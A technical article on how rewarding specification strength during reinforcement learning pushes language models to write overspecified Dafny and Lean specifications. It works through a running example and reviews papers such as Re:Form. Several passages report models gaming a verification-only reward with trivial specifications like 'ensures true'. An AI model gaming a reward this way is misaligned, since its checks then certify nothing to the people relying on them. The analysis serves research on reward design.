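# Overspecification when training rewards strong specifications for verified code

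## Specifications, their strength and the reward for it

A formal specification states what a program must do, in a language precise enough for software to check. Overspecification occurs when a specification forbids behaviour that the person asking for the program would have accepted, so some correct program fails it. This has become a practical concern because researchers now train language models to write specifications and reward them for strength, roughly how much behaviour a specification rules out. They added that reward to fix the opposite problem, specifications that permit too much.

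### What a verifier proves

A specification has a precondition, which describes the inputs on which the program must work, and a postcondition, which defines the correct outputs for each of those inputs. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, marks preconditions with the keyword `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`. The Dafny method below, which will be the running example, returns the position of a largest element in an array.

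```
method LargestAt(a: array<int>) returns (p: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures 0 <= p < a.Length
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[p]
{
  p := 0;
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= p < i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= a[p]
  {
    if a[i] > a[p] { p := i; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code scans the array from left to right and stores the position of the largest element so far in `p`, counting positions from 0. Its precondition is that the array has at least one element. Its postcondition is that `p` is a position in the array and that no element is larger than the one at `p`. The `invariant` lines are hints for the proof and are not part of the method's specification.

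Dafny tries to prove that, for every input satisfying the precondition, the method finishes, causes no run-time error such as reading outside the array, and returns a value satisfying the postcondition. It translates the code and its annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver called Z3. A successful proof covers all of these inputs, while a test suite covers only a handful. A failed proof is less informative. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) notes that the verifier sometimes fails to confirm a specification that holds, but never confirms one that doesn't.

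When Dafny checks code that calls a method, it uses the method's specification and ignores its body. It can therefore prove only what would hold for any body that satisfies the specification. The official Dafny guide gives the example of a method `Abs` that computes absolute values but whose only postcondition is `0 <= y`. Dafny cannot prove that `Abs(3)` equals 3, because a method that always returned 0 would also satisfy that postcondition.

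### Strength and intent

A specification consists of a precondition P and a postcondition Q. It allows a behaviour, meaning an input x paired with an output y, when P(x) implies Q(x, y). One specification is stronger than another if the other allows every behaviour it allows and at least one more. Two specifications with the same precondition can be compared by checking whether one postcondition implies the other.

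Here are three postconditions for the running example, all under the precondition that the array is not empty:

```
// range postcondition
ensures 0 <= p < a.Length

// maximum postcondition
ensures 0 <= p < a.Length
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[p]

// first-position postcondition
ensures 0 <= p < a.Length
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[p]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < p ==> a[k] != a[p]
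```

On the input [5,2,5], the range postcondition allows 0, 1 and 2, the maximum postcondition allows 0 and 2, and the first-position postcondition allows only 0. Each postcondition is stronger than the one before it. Dafny can prove that the left-to-right scan satisfies all three, though the last needs one more invariant, so verification alone gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The three postconditions differ in how well they match the intent, the set of input-output behaviours that the person asking for the program would accept. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) treats the intent as a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs, and calls a specification faithful when it describes the same relation. The request was for the index of "a" largest element, so for [5,2,5] both 0 and 2 are acceptable. The range postcondition is weak because it allows behaviour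 that the intent forbids. For example, a method that returned 0 for every array would verify. The maximum postcondition is faithful. The first-position postcondition is overspecified because it forbids behaviour that the intent allows. If the scan used `>=` instead of `>`, it would return the last of several equal maxima, which is a correct answer to the request but violates the postcondition.

Whether the "no earlier position" condition is excessive depends on the wording of the request and can't be determined from the formula alone. One example in Agarwal and colleagues is a search task that explicitly asks for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array. A specification without the condition would be faulty for this task, since for the number 20 in [10,20,20,20,30] it would accept position 3 when the answer is 1. The same condition is overspecified when the request doesn't ask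 for the leftmost position.

Looking for traces of the algorithm also does little to detect overspecification. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the usual ideal, in which a specification relates only inputs and outputs and leaves out how the program gets from one to the other. That rule catches a specification that translates the code line by line. But the first-position postcondition passes because it doesn't mention loops or scanning, even though it fits only programs that break ties as the scan does.

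A specification can be both weak and overspecified. Without its middle line, the first-position postcondition requires only that `p` be in range and have no equal element before it. On [5,2,5] this allows 0 and 1, so it accepts a wrong answer (1) and rejects a right one (2). The scan still satisfies it. This postcondition is neither stronger nor weaker than the maximum postcondition, so adding clauses to a weak specification need not lead to the faithful one.

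### The second route, through the precondition

A specification can also become too strong because its precondition is too weak. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code generation in the proof language Lean, explains that if the precondition admits more inputs while the postcondition stays fixed, the program must meet the postcondition on the new inputs too, so fewer programs pass. In one of its examples, the correct precondition is that an index k is smaller than the length of a sequence. If k may also equal the length, the program must handle k = 5 on a five-element sequence, which has no element at that index.

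Suppose someone deletes `requires a.Length > 0` from the running example. The specification must now define what happens on an empty array, which the request didn't mention. The code above happens to return 0 in that case. A specification with the clause `a.Length == 0 ==> p == 0`, and its other conditions limited to non-empty arrays, describes the code accurately. But programs that return −1 on an empty array, or crash because they start by reading `a[0]`, fail this specification even though they may be correct on every input the request covers.

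Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take this approach deliberately in *SpecRL*. Their example is a method that returns the maximum of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. They count a precondition excluding empty arrays as a defect, because the program has well-defined behaviour for them, and their improved specification includes the −1. This describes the program better, but it is overspecification for a user who never meant to pass in an empty array.

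Both routes occur in practice. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) manually compares specifications written by Claude Opus 4.5 for 110 programs with manual solutions. One generated postcondition required the index of the first occurrence, contrary to the intent of the natural-language description, which is nearly identical to the running example. Three other specifications had preconditions that were too weak. All four agreed with the code. They account for 3.6% of the programs, a low rate, but it comes from prompting a model and is only weak evidence of what happens when training rewards strong specifications.

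### Acceptance rate and rejection rate

Researchers grade specifications by whether they accept correct behaviour and whether they reject incorrect behaviour. They usually call these properties soundness and completeness, but different papers use the terms in opposite senses. Agarwal and colleagues call a specification complete when it accepts every correct input-output pair and sound when it accepts no others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) follow the same convention in *VerusEval*, a framework for grading specifications of Rust programs. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reverses the terms, so that a sound postcondition accepts all the intended outputs and a complete one rejects all the unintended ones. Huang and colleagues also use soundness for acceptance and completeness for rejection, but they measure against what the program does, not what anyone intended.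 *Spec-Harness* (2026) calls acceptance "correctness" and rejection "completeness".

*VERINA* and Agarwal and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the same way for postconditions, but not for preconditions. A precondition that excludes a valid input is unsound by *VERINA*'s definitions and incomplete by those of Agarwal and colleagues.

The word "weak" can also mislead. *DafnyCert* (2026) calls a specification weak if two programs that both verify against it can return different outputs for the same valid input. By that definition, the maximum postcondition is weak, because one program may return 0 on [5,2,5] and another may return 2. The first-position postcondition is strong. The definition suits tasks with exactly one right answer, but where the intent leaves a choice, it labels the faithful specification as defective. From here on, "weak" means weaker than the intent warrants.

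Two plainer terms avoid the rest of the confusion. The acceptance rate is the share of correct input-output pairs that a specification accepts. The rejection rate is the share of incorrect pairs that it rejects. A low acceptance rate is the sign of overspecification, and a low rejection rate is the sign of weakness. For the input [5,2,5], take 0 and 2 as the correct outputs and, as incorrect ones, 1 (a position holding a smaller element) and 3 (no position at all):

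| Postcondition | Outputs accepted | Acceptance rate | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2/2 | 0/2 |
| Range | 0, 1, 2 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Maximum | 0, 2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| First-position | 0 | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| First-position without the maximum clause | 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These figures depend on who labels the pairs. If the labeller marks only the scan's output as correct, the first-position postcondition scores perfectly in both columns.

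### Why training rewards strength

Training methods differ in what the model is given. Yan and colleagues give it a finished Dafny program and have it add the specification. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives it a problem description, input constraints and test cases, but no program, and has it write the specification in Lean. The training loop is much the same in both. The model writes several candidate specifications for one task, and a checker, which may be a verifier, a set of tests or some combination, scores each one. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the candidates that scored well.

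"Well" here means better than the other candidates for the same task. The method, group relative policy optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where its purpose was to save memory: an earlier method trained a second large model to estimate what score to expect, and this one uses the average of the group instead. For a group of G candidates with scores r₁ to r_G, the advantage of candidate i is

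$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of candidates with a positive advantage and lowers that of candidates with a negative one, within limits on how far a single update can move the model. Groups are small: four candidates in the experiments of Yan and colleagues, eight in those of Huang and colleagues.

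Suppose the score is 1 if the specification verifies and 0 if it doesn't, and a group for the running example contains `ensures true`, the range postcondition, the maximum postcondition and a fourth candidate that fails to compile. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the first three each get an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. The empty specification, `ensures true`, gets as much reward as the faithful one, the maximum postcondition. Over many groups it should get more, because it verifies for any program, while the maximum postcondition verifies only when the model also gets the invariants right. The precondition `requires false` also lets every program pass, because no input satisfies it. Yan and colleagues found that models do exploit a verification-only reward by writing trivial specifications.

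Training therefore adds a reward for strength. Some designs measure strength by comparing the candidate with an existing specification, and others by counting the wrong outputs it rejects. If such a measure gives the four candidates scores of 0.5, 0.6, 1.0 and 0, their advantages become roughly −0.07, +0.21, +1.33 and −1.47. The empty specification now falls below the group's average, and the maximum postcondition receives most of the positive advantage.

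Graded scores also help the model learn from hard tasks. If every candidate in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. In the *AuXSpec* runs, no candidate passed every check in 37% of the specification-writing groups for the larger of two models and 47% for the smaller. A pass-or-fail reward would have given every candidate in those groups the same score, while partial credit produced some difference in score in more than 86% of them.

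Dividing by the group's own standard deviation also magnifies small differences in strength. The formula responds only to relative differences, so scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 1 produce exactly the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. When all the candidates in a group verify, a slight edge in measured strength can therefore affect the update as much as a large one. Wang and colleagues in *AuXSpec* divide instead by the standard deviation over the whole training batch, which keeps the effect of a slight edge small as long as scores elsewhere in the batch vary more widely. The update still favors the stronger candidate.

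## Why a strength reward leads towards the program itself

If a reward always scores the stronger of two verified specifications higher, the highest-scoring specification is the one that allows exactly what the given program does. Whether that specification is good depends on how much choice the request left open, which nobody can determine from the program.

### The strongest specification that verifies

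From here on, P stands for the set of the program's behaviours instead of a precondition. It contains every pair (x, y) such that the program can return y on input x. R is the set of pairs that the intent allows, and S is the set that the specification allows. If the request doesn't cover an input, R pairs that input with every possible output, because the person asking doesn't care what happens there. S does the same for inputs that the precondition excludes. For simplicity, suppose the program returns something on every input, as the left-to-right scan does.

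In these terms the program is correct if P ⊆ R, the specification verifies if P ⊆ S, and the specification is faithful if S = R. A strength score rises as S \ P shrinks, where S \ P is the set of behaviours that the specification allows and the program never produces. Verification keeps P inside S, so the score reaches its maximum when S contains nothing else:

$$P \subseteq S \quad\text{and}\quad S \setminus P = \varnothing \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S = P$$

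A specification with S = P is both sound and complete in the program-relative sense of Huang and colleagues. Every specification that verifies contains P, so S = P is the strongest of them. Rewarding strength among verified specifications therefore also leads to S = P, even if the score never compares S with P.

If the program is correct but R is larger than P, then R \ P contains correct results that other programs might return, and the specification S = P forbids all of them.

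Some counting with the running example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take the eight arrays of length 3 whose elements are all 2 or 5, and let the output be any of the three positions. That makes 24 pairs. The scan produces 8 of them, one per array. The request accepts 15, because an array with repeated maxima has several right answers. Suppose the strength score is the share of the 16 pairs outside P that a postcondition rejects:

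| Postcondition | Pairs allowed | Strength score | Correct pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 24 | 0/16 | 15/15 |
| Maximum | 15 | 9/16 | 15/15 |
| First-position | 8 | 16/16 | 8/15 |

The faithful postcondition scores 56%. The seven pairs it loses points on are all right answers, so it can't improve its score without becoming overspecified. In a training group of these three candidates, the advantages are −1.27, +0.10 and +1.17. Later, in a group split evenly between the maximum and the first-position postconditions, every faithful candidate has an advantage of −1.

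Two things can stop a strength reward from pushing the specification all the way to S = P. First, the model must prove what it writes, so it earns nothing for the first-position postcondition if it can't find the extra invariant. Second, real scores often use a finite list N of supposedly wrong pairs, chosen by the reward's designers, and give full marks to any verified specification that allows none of them. If every pair in N is wrong by the intent, the faithful specification gets full marks and a stronger one gains nothing. But if N contains even one pair from R \ P, the faithful specification falls short and an overspecified one can score higher.

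### Strongest postconditions

In the theory of program verification, this end point is the program's strongest postcondition. For a given condition on the starting state, it describes exactly the final states the program can reach, and it implies every other postcondition that holds.

*Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (Dijkstra, 1975) works backwards from a postcondition. It defines the weakest precondition wp(C, Q) of a program C and a postcondition Q, which holds for exactly those starting states from which C is certain to stop in a state satisfying Q. For programs that always stop, the strongest postcondition of C, started under a condition A, implies Q exactly when A implies wp(C, Q), so the two notions are interchangeable.

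Dijkstra held that we know what a program can do once we can derive its weakest precondition for any postcondition, a passage that Harrison (1998), in *Formalizing Dijkstra*, quotes. Much less turns out to be enough. Dijkstra, Rem and colleagues (1982), in *From predicate transformers to predicates*, proved that

$$wp(C, Q) \;=\; wp(C, \text{true}) \;\land\; \forall z.\,\bigl( wp(C, \text{final state} \neq z) \,\lor\, Q(z) \bigr)$$

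To be sure that C will establish Q, we need to know that C will stop and that it can't end in a state where Q is false. So we know everything about C's results once we know from which starting states it is certain to stop and which final states it is certain to avoid.

Facts about states the program avoids and the wrong outputs in a strength score both have the form "on this input, the program does not return z." A specification that rejects every output the program can't produce contains all of these facts. It therefore fixes every detail of the program's results, including those the person asking never cared about.

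These theorems hold for any program and any condition, so they apply unchanged to specifications written by a language model. But they relate specifications only to programs, not to the intent.

Dijkstra's 1975 paper also includes a program for the running example, finding the position of a maximum. When the next element equals the largest so far, the program may keep the old position or move to the new one, so it can return any position of a maximum. For that program P = R, and the strongest postcondition is the faithful one. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, work only with deterministic methods, whose P contains a single output for each input.

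### Where the request leaves a choice

Using a deterministic program as the target is harmless when the request allows only one output per input. A correct program must return that output, so P and R agree on every input the request covers. Examples include returning the value of the largest element (though not its position) and sorting integers, since equal integers are interchangeable.

Ties are the simplest case where the two sets differ. *Designing Specifications*, a text on software design, describes two versions of a `find` procedure that can return different positions when a value occurs more than once. Both satisfy a specification that requires only that the returned index hold the value. The implementor chooses the position when writing the code, and callers can't predict which one they will get. The strongest postcondition of either version would require that version's choice, so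 the other version would fail it.

The same problem arises in route finding. When two routes are equally short, a program returns whichever one its search reaches first, and a specification of that program's exact behavior would require that route. Similarly, if a user asks for the distinct words of a text in any order and there are ten of them, 3,628,800 orderings are correct, but the strongest postcondition of a deterministic program allows only the one it returns.

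Error handling is a less obvious place where a specification can leave a choice open. A program that tries to remove an item from an empty queue could return a special value, set an error flag or raise an exception. The Vienna Development Method (VDM), a formal method that grew out of IBM's Vienna laboratory in the 1970s, has a notation for naming the error condition while leaving the way of signalling it to the implementation. If two error conditions hold at once, a VDM specification can allow either error, so the implementor can test for them in any order. A finished program tests in one order and signals in one way, so using the program as its own specification (S = P) fixes both choices.

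The gap between the sets is widest on inputs that the request doesn't cover, because R contains every output there and the program returns only one. A strength score computed over all inputs therefore rewards a model for describing what the program happens to do on those inputs, such as returning 0 when the scan is given an empty array.

### One program, two intents

No score computed from the program and the candidate specification alone can reliably detect where the choice lies and stop at R.

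Suppose Ann asks for the position of a largest element, and Ben asks for the position of the first largest element. Both are given the same left-to-right scan, which is correct for both tasks. The faithful specification is the maximum postcondition for Ann and the first-position postcondition for Ben. Since the program is the same, each postcondition gets the same score in both cases. If the first-position postcondition scores higher, the ranking is wrong for Ann, and if the maximum postcondition scores higher, it is wrong for Ben. If they tie, the score doesn't distinguish the faithful specification from an unfaithful one for either of them.

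The same reasoning works for any two different intents R₁ and R₂ with P ⊆ R₁ ∩ R₂. No function of P and S can both rank R₁ strictly first when the intent is R₁ and rank R₂ strictly first when the intent is R₂.

This argument applies whether the score rewards or penalises strength. It also applies to a score that uses far more tests of the same program, and to a judging model that reads only the code. But we can't use it to predict which way the errors will go. For that we need the earlier derivation, which shows that a strength reward is right about Ben and wrong about Ann.

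Information from outside P can indicate which specification is right. The obvious source is the wording of the request, and a method name such as `FirstLargest` is weaker evidence of the same kind. A second correct program also helps. If Ann also accepts a scan that returns the last maximum, the specification has to allow both results, so the first-position postcondition is too strong. Even general knowledge about what people usually want could make a score right more often than not, since the argument only rules out a score that is right in both cases.

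Showing the request to the model that writes the specification won't solve the problem if the score still depends only on the program's outputs. Even a model that reads Ann's request carefully would earn more by describing the scan.

*Specifications*, a chapter of Liskov and Guttag's standard textbook *Program Development in Java*, states the goal in terms of programs instead of behaviours. It calls the set of programs that satisfy a specification its "specificand set". A good specification is restrictive enough to keep unacceptable programs out of this set and general enough to let acceptable ones in. Both requirements apply whoever or whatever wrote the specification, but somebody still has to decide which programs are acceptable. Training setups that start from a finished program test the two requirements unevenly. Verification checks generality on a single acceptable program, while the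 strength reward can check restrictiveness on as many wrong outputs as the designers choose to generate.

### The right behaviours, stated as an algorithm

People also use "overspecified" for a fault that has nothing to do with rejecting correct programs. Consider a method that returns the largest value `m` in a non-empty array, a task with one right answer per input. Here are two ways to specify it in Dafny:

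```
// states what makes m correct
ensures m in a[..]
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m

// states how to compute m
ensures m == Largest(a[..])

function Largest(s: seq<int>): int
  requires |s| > 0
{
  if |s| == 1 then s[0]
  else
    var rest := Largest(s[..|s|-1]);
    if s[|s|-1] > rest then s[|s|-1] else rest
}
```

Both versions allow the same behaviours, so every correct program satisfies both. The second is still worse for most purposes, because a reader has to work through the recursion to see whether it matches the request, and a mistake in the recursion would become part of the specification. The first-position postcondition, by contrast, is declarative but too strict.

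MIT's *Software Construction* course (6.005) compares specifications along three separate dimensions: strength, determinism and declarativeness. Determinism is whether a specification leaves the implementor any choice of output. Declarativeness is whether it describes the output or the steps for computing it. `Largest` differs from its declarative counterpart only in declarativeness.

A strength score depends only on the set S, so the two versions above get equal credit if both verify. The score pushes a model towards putting algorithms in specifications only indirectly. To reach S = P for a complicated program, a model would normally have to discover a property that singles out the program's results, but it can avoid this by copying the computation into a function and requiring the same result. *AuXSpec* gives such tautological specifications only a small partial score.

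Bertrand Meyer's definition of overspecification covers both faults. In a list of seven "sins" of specification writers, Meyer (1985) defined it as an element of the text that corresponds to features of a possible solution but to no feature of the problem. `Largest` qualifies because its recursion belongs to a solution. The first-position condition qualifies for Ann, since breaking ties towards the front is a feature of the scan, but not for Ben, whose problem includes it. The list also contains "silence", a feature of the problem that nothing in the text covers, which roughly corresponds to weakness. Meyer's definition of overspecification works for machine-written text as well as human text, but applying it takes a reader who knows the problem. By the identification argument, a tool that has only the program can't replace that reader.

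VDM has a more mechanical test, for a fault called implementation bias. A VDM specification of a data type describes a stored state and the operations on it. The state is biased if it has two different values for which every sequence of operations gives the same results.

For example, the natural model of a queue's state is the sequence of items still waiting. A biased model keeps every item that ever entered, along with a counter of how many have left. In the biased model, the items a, b, c with a counter of 1 and the items b, c with a counter of 0 are different states, but both represent a queue in which b and c are waiting, and no operation can distinguish them. The two models produce the same behaviour, so the biased one doesn't forbid any correct result.

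VDM's basic proof method requires a function that reconstructs the specification's state from the program's state. If a program stores only the waiting items, no such function exists for the biased model, because the program doesn't keep the history. The method therefore can't verify the program, even though its behaviour is correct. A more general proof rule, which uses a relation between states instead of a function, can verify it.

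Whether a model is biased depends on the operations. If the queue's removal operation didn't show which item it removed, the sequence of waiting items would be biased, because a count of the items would be enough.

Someone could also apply the test to a model-written specification of a queue or a database. But the test concerns hidden state, and the specifications in the running example describe a single call and have none, so the first-position postcondition passes trivially. A specification can thus be free of implementation bias and still reject nearly half of the correct results, as in the count above.

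### The dispute over executable specifications

Many rewards depend on running the specification on test cases, so it has to be executable. Around 1990, researchers disagreed about whether specifications should be. Hayes and Jones (1989) warned in *Specifications are not (necessarily) executable* against restricting specification languages to constructs that a computer can run. Fuchs (1992) replied in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* that running a specification is one of the best ways to find out whether it matches what users want.

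Fuchs's summary of the case against executable specifications includes both of the faults above: implementors may copy the specification's algorithm even where another would be better, and the specification may produce one particular result where a more abstract one would allow several. Hayes and Jones also argued that proving general properties is more powerful than running individual cases, and that an implementation with different data structures is harder to verify against an executable specification than against an abstract one.

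Their example of lost choice is sorting records by a key when some keys are equal. Insertion sort keeps records with equal keys in their original order, while quicksort may not, and a specification should permit both. Fuchs answered with a specification in a logic language, where a program states relations and the computer searches for values that satisfy them. The specification requires the output to be a permutation of the input with its keys in order. Given the records (2, b), (2, c) and (1, a), it returns both acceptable orderings.

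Fuchs did the same with a second example, the task of finding edits that turn one file into another. If the old file has two identical lines and the new file has one, running the specification produces both single deletions, plus three solutions that delete both lines and add one back. So an executable specification doesn't have to allow only one result.

Fuchs's specifications generate outputs, often by slow search, but computing a training reward only requires checking whether a given output is allowed. A loop over the array can already check the maximum postcondition by testing whether any element is larger than the one at `p`. A specification therefore doesn't have to single out one of several tied positions to be run as a check.

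Some pressure remains, because not every condition can run in its natural form. The usual definition of a least common multiple M requires that no smaller common multiple exist among the natural numbers. Fuchs generated M with a search that stops at the product of the two inputs, which is always large enough. Hayes and Jones doubted that specifiers can always find such a limit. Fuchs conceded that finding one may be difficult and suggested an educated guess. But a guess that is too low would exclude the right answer, making the executable version overspecified even though the original was not.

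Their square-root example is harder still to execute. It accepts any floating-point number within 0.01 of the true root, meaning that some real number within that distance has the right square. Fuchs objected that nobody could use this condition even to test a proposed answer. A model whose reward depends on execution would have to write something else. It could require the output to equal the result of one particular approximation routine. That specification would run, but it would reject every other acceptable approximation.

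Later work narrowed the gap between the two sides. *Agile specifications* (2009) argued that two decades of technical advances might make it possible to run declarative specifications alongside ordinary code. In *AuXSpec*, Wang and colleagues combine the two positions for machine-written specifications. Each problem in their dataset has a declarative postcondition for people and proofs, and an executable one for tests. A theorem states that the two agree on all valid inputs. For 35.5% of the 3,037 problems, Lean could derive the executable form directly from the declarative one. For the rest, a language model wrote it separately.

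Attempts to prove the theorem exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed every test and every check by a judging model. In 19 of them, the error was in the declarative postcondition, which the tests never run. The proofs therefore remove a risk of the two-part format, which is that one specification passes the tests while users rely on another.

Agreement between the two postconditions can't show that either one matches the request. Wang and colleagues had an expert review 300 of the problems, and the expert found nine in which both postconditions shared the same misunderstanding. An unrequested first-position condition could go undetected in the same way, because the postconditions would still agree if both contained it.

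## Rewards for implying a reference specification or matching the program

A strength reward can compare the generated specification with another specification of the same program or with the program itself. The verifier does both comparisons, so a pass is a proof and doesn't depend on the choice of test cases.

### The three rewards in Re:Form

Yan and colleagues compare their model's specification with another specification. They prompt the model for the strongest possible annotation of a finished program without stating what the program is for.

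The comparison needs a reference specification for every training program. Yan and colleagues assembled about 20,000 Dafny programs, most of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated from Python. Claude also wrote the specifications, revising them for up to ten rounds in response to the verifier's error messages, and people only spot-checked the results. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on 3,000 examples to teach them Dafny, then ran reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs and tested the models on 512 they hadn't seen.

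The reward has three parts. The model earns a syntax reward if its output compiles and a verification reward if Dafny proves that the program satisfies the specification. It earns the third part, the subset reward, if the generated specification is at least as strong as the reference. Dafny has to prove two implications for this:

$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{ref}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{gen}}$$

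$$\mathrm{Pre}_{\mathrm{ref}} \Rightarrow (\mathrm{Post}_{\mathrm{gen}} \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Together, the two implications guarantee that the generated specification allows nothing that the reference forbids. The first ensures that the generated specification covers every input the reference covers, so the generated postcondition applies to all of those inputs. The second ensures that any output satisfying that postcondition also satisfies the reference's.

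The first implication stops the model from strengthening its specification just by excluding inputs. If the reference for the running example requires a non-empty array, a candidate that requires at least four elements fails, no matter how precise its postcondition is. A candidate that drops the precondition and also describes what the scan does on an empty array passes.

### What the subset reward changed

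Yan and colleagues call the share of generated specifications that pass both implications the superiority rate. These are their results for a single attempt per program:

| Model | Training | Verifies | Superiority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Fine-tuning only | 48.0% | 26.6% |
| 3 billion | Verification reward | 85.2% | 30.7% |
| 3 billion | Subset reward added | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 14 billion | Fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
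| 14 billion | Verification reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | Subset reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

With the verification reward alone, the superiority rate fell steadily during training. The models dropped clauses they couldn't prove and added trivial ones such as `ensures 500 <= 5000`. The rate in the table is still slightly higher with that reward than with fine-tuning, so it probably rose early in training before it fell.

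The loss of quality is clearer among the specifications that verified. After training on verification alone, at most 36% of the smaller model's verified specifications matched the reference's strength, assuming that every specification that passed the implications also verified. That figure was 55% before training and 60% with the subset reward added. Adding the subset reward also lowered the verification rate, because stronger specifications are harder to prove.

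The gain carried over to harder programs that chain several functions together, where the 14-billion-parameter model's superiority rate rose from 4.7% after fine-tuning to 7.7% after reinforcement learning. The subset reward clearly stops the slide into weak specifications, as Yan and colleagues intended, but none of these figures measures overspecification.

### A floor the model can't see

Let F be the set of behaviours that the reference allows. With P for the program's behaviours and S for those the generated specification allows, a specification earns all three rewards if Dafny can prove

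$$P \subseteq S \subseteq F$$

A specification must be at least as strong as the reference, and only the program limits how much stronger it can be. The references verify against their programs, so P always lies inside F. A specification that copies the program, with S = P, therefore earns full credit whenever the model can prove it.

For the running example, the outcome depends on which postcondition happens to be the reference:

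| Generated postcondition | Reference: range | Reference: maximum | Reference: first-position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Maximum | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| First-position | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If the reference is the range or the maximum postcondition, the faithful specification gets the same reward as the overspecified one. The subset reward is binary, so a specification gets no extra reward for being stronger than the reference, as Huang and colleagues point out when they compare it with their own graded reward. In this respect, it encourages overspecification less than a score that keeps rising until S = P.

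If the reference is itself overspecified, the faithful specification fails. Claude wrote the references from code, without a user's request, so it could not know which details of a program's behaviour mattered.

The reward also encourages stronger specifications indirectly, because the model never sees the reference. It has to guess how strong its specification must be, and a stronger one implies more of the possible references. Suppose that for programs like the scan, half the references were the range postcondition, 40% the maximum postcondition and 10% the first-position postcondition. The three candidates would then pass the implication checks 50%, 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. A model that learned from many such programs would do best by writing the strongest specification it could prove.

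The difficulty of the proof can offset the incentive to overspecify. If a failed proof earns nothing, and the model can prove the maximum postcondition 95% of the time but the first-position postcondition only 80% of the time, their expected rewards are 0.855 and 0.80, so the faithful specification earns more on average. If the model's success rate on the harder first-position proof rises to 90%, the overspecified one earns more. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a binary reward could favour overspecification more as models get better at proofs.

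The failure analysis in Re:Form couldn't have detected overspecification. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of the 3-billion-parameter model and classified 60 as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. They had no category for specifications that are too strong, because those normally pass every check and so aren't counted as failures.

One of the printed failures also shows how arbitrary a floor can be. The program processes a weather record, and the reference requires every value in it, including humidity and pressure, to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The model's precondition requires humidity and pressure to be at least 0. This excludes inputs that the reference admits, such as a humidity of −5, so the first implication is false and the specification fails. The model's bounds on humidity and pressure were probably closer to what a user would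 want than the reference's.

### Postconditions counted as novel

Yan and colleagues present some of the extra strength as evidence of exploration. To decide whether a postcondition is novel, they combine all the postconditions that the fine-tuned model wrote for the same program in 128 attempts. The new one counts as novel if adding it narrows the set of allowed outputs. Rewording an old postcondition or repeating the precondition doesn't count.

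After reinforcement learning, the model produced a novel postcondition in at least one of 128 attempts for about 8% of programs. A variant trained without the verification reward did so for over 17%. Novelty here means only added strength, so the measure can't distinguish a postcondition that captures a missing part of the intent from one that captures an accidental detail of the code.

The larger figure, 17%, may include postconditions that aren't true of the program, because the novelty test doesn't require them to be. Without verification, the two implications don't keep P inside S, and even `ensures false` would pass them, since a false statement implies everything. The variant's verification rate was only modestly lower than the main model's, so training didn't collapse into contradictions.

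Their main example is `ApplyFading`, a method that turns a list of real numbers into a list of complex numbers. The novel postcondition requires the real part of each result to equal the input times a constant k if the flag `selective` is on, and the input times 4.0 if it is off. The program's loop performs exactly this multiplication.

Whether that is intent depends on where the 4.0 came from. If someone asked for signals to be scaled by 4 in the non-selective case, the postcondition states a requirement that the reference had missed. If a programmer picked 4.0 as a placeholder, the postcondition turns it into a requirement, and changing the constant would break the specification. We can't tell which from the method's name. The fine-tuned model had already written the formula as a loop invariant. Reinforcement learning moved it from the proof to the postcondition, so other implementations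 now have to satisfy it too.

The other three examples of novelty are a loop invariant, clauses listing what a loop may modify, and clauses proving that loops end. All three are proof hints inside the method body, so they can't reject another program. `ApplyFading` is therefore the only novel postcondition shown, and one example is too few to tell how many of the 8% describe intent.

A separate comparison in the paper gives a clearer case, a program that searches a square grid for a princess. The reference's precondition requires the grid to contain one. The model trained with the subset reward dropped this condition and added that at least one coordinate of the result must be −1 if there is no princess. Yan and colleagues count this as better coverage of the program's logic. For a user whose grids always contain a princess, it is overspecification through a weak precondition, because a program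 that raised an error on a grid without one would now violate the specification.

As printed, this specification isn't strictly stronger than the reference, although they also say it is. On a grid with a princess, it accepts the position (−1, 5), which the reference forbids.

Yan and colleagues report that novelty and the superiority rate are strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.86 and 0.97, and conclude that the improvement comes from exploration. But the data points differ in how many attempts the model had, and more attempts raise both rates, so the two would correlate even if novelty contributed nothing.

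### Requiring the specification to match the program

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with Re:Form, evaluates specifications without a reference, because references might be wrong. Its equivalence score is also binary. A specification passes if Dafny can prove that the program satisfies it and that it allows no output other than the program's.

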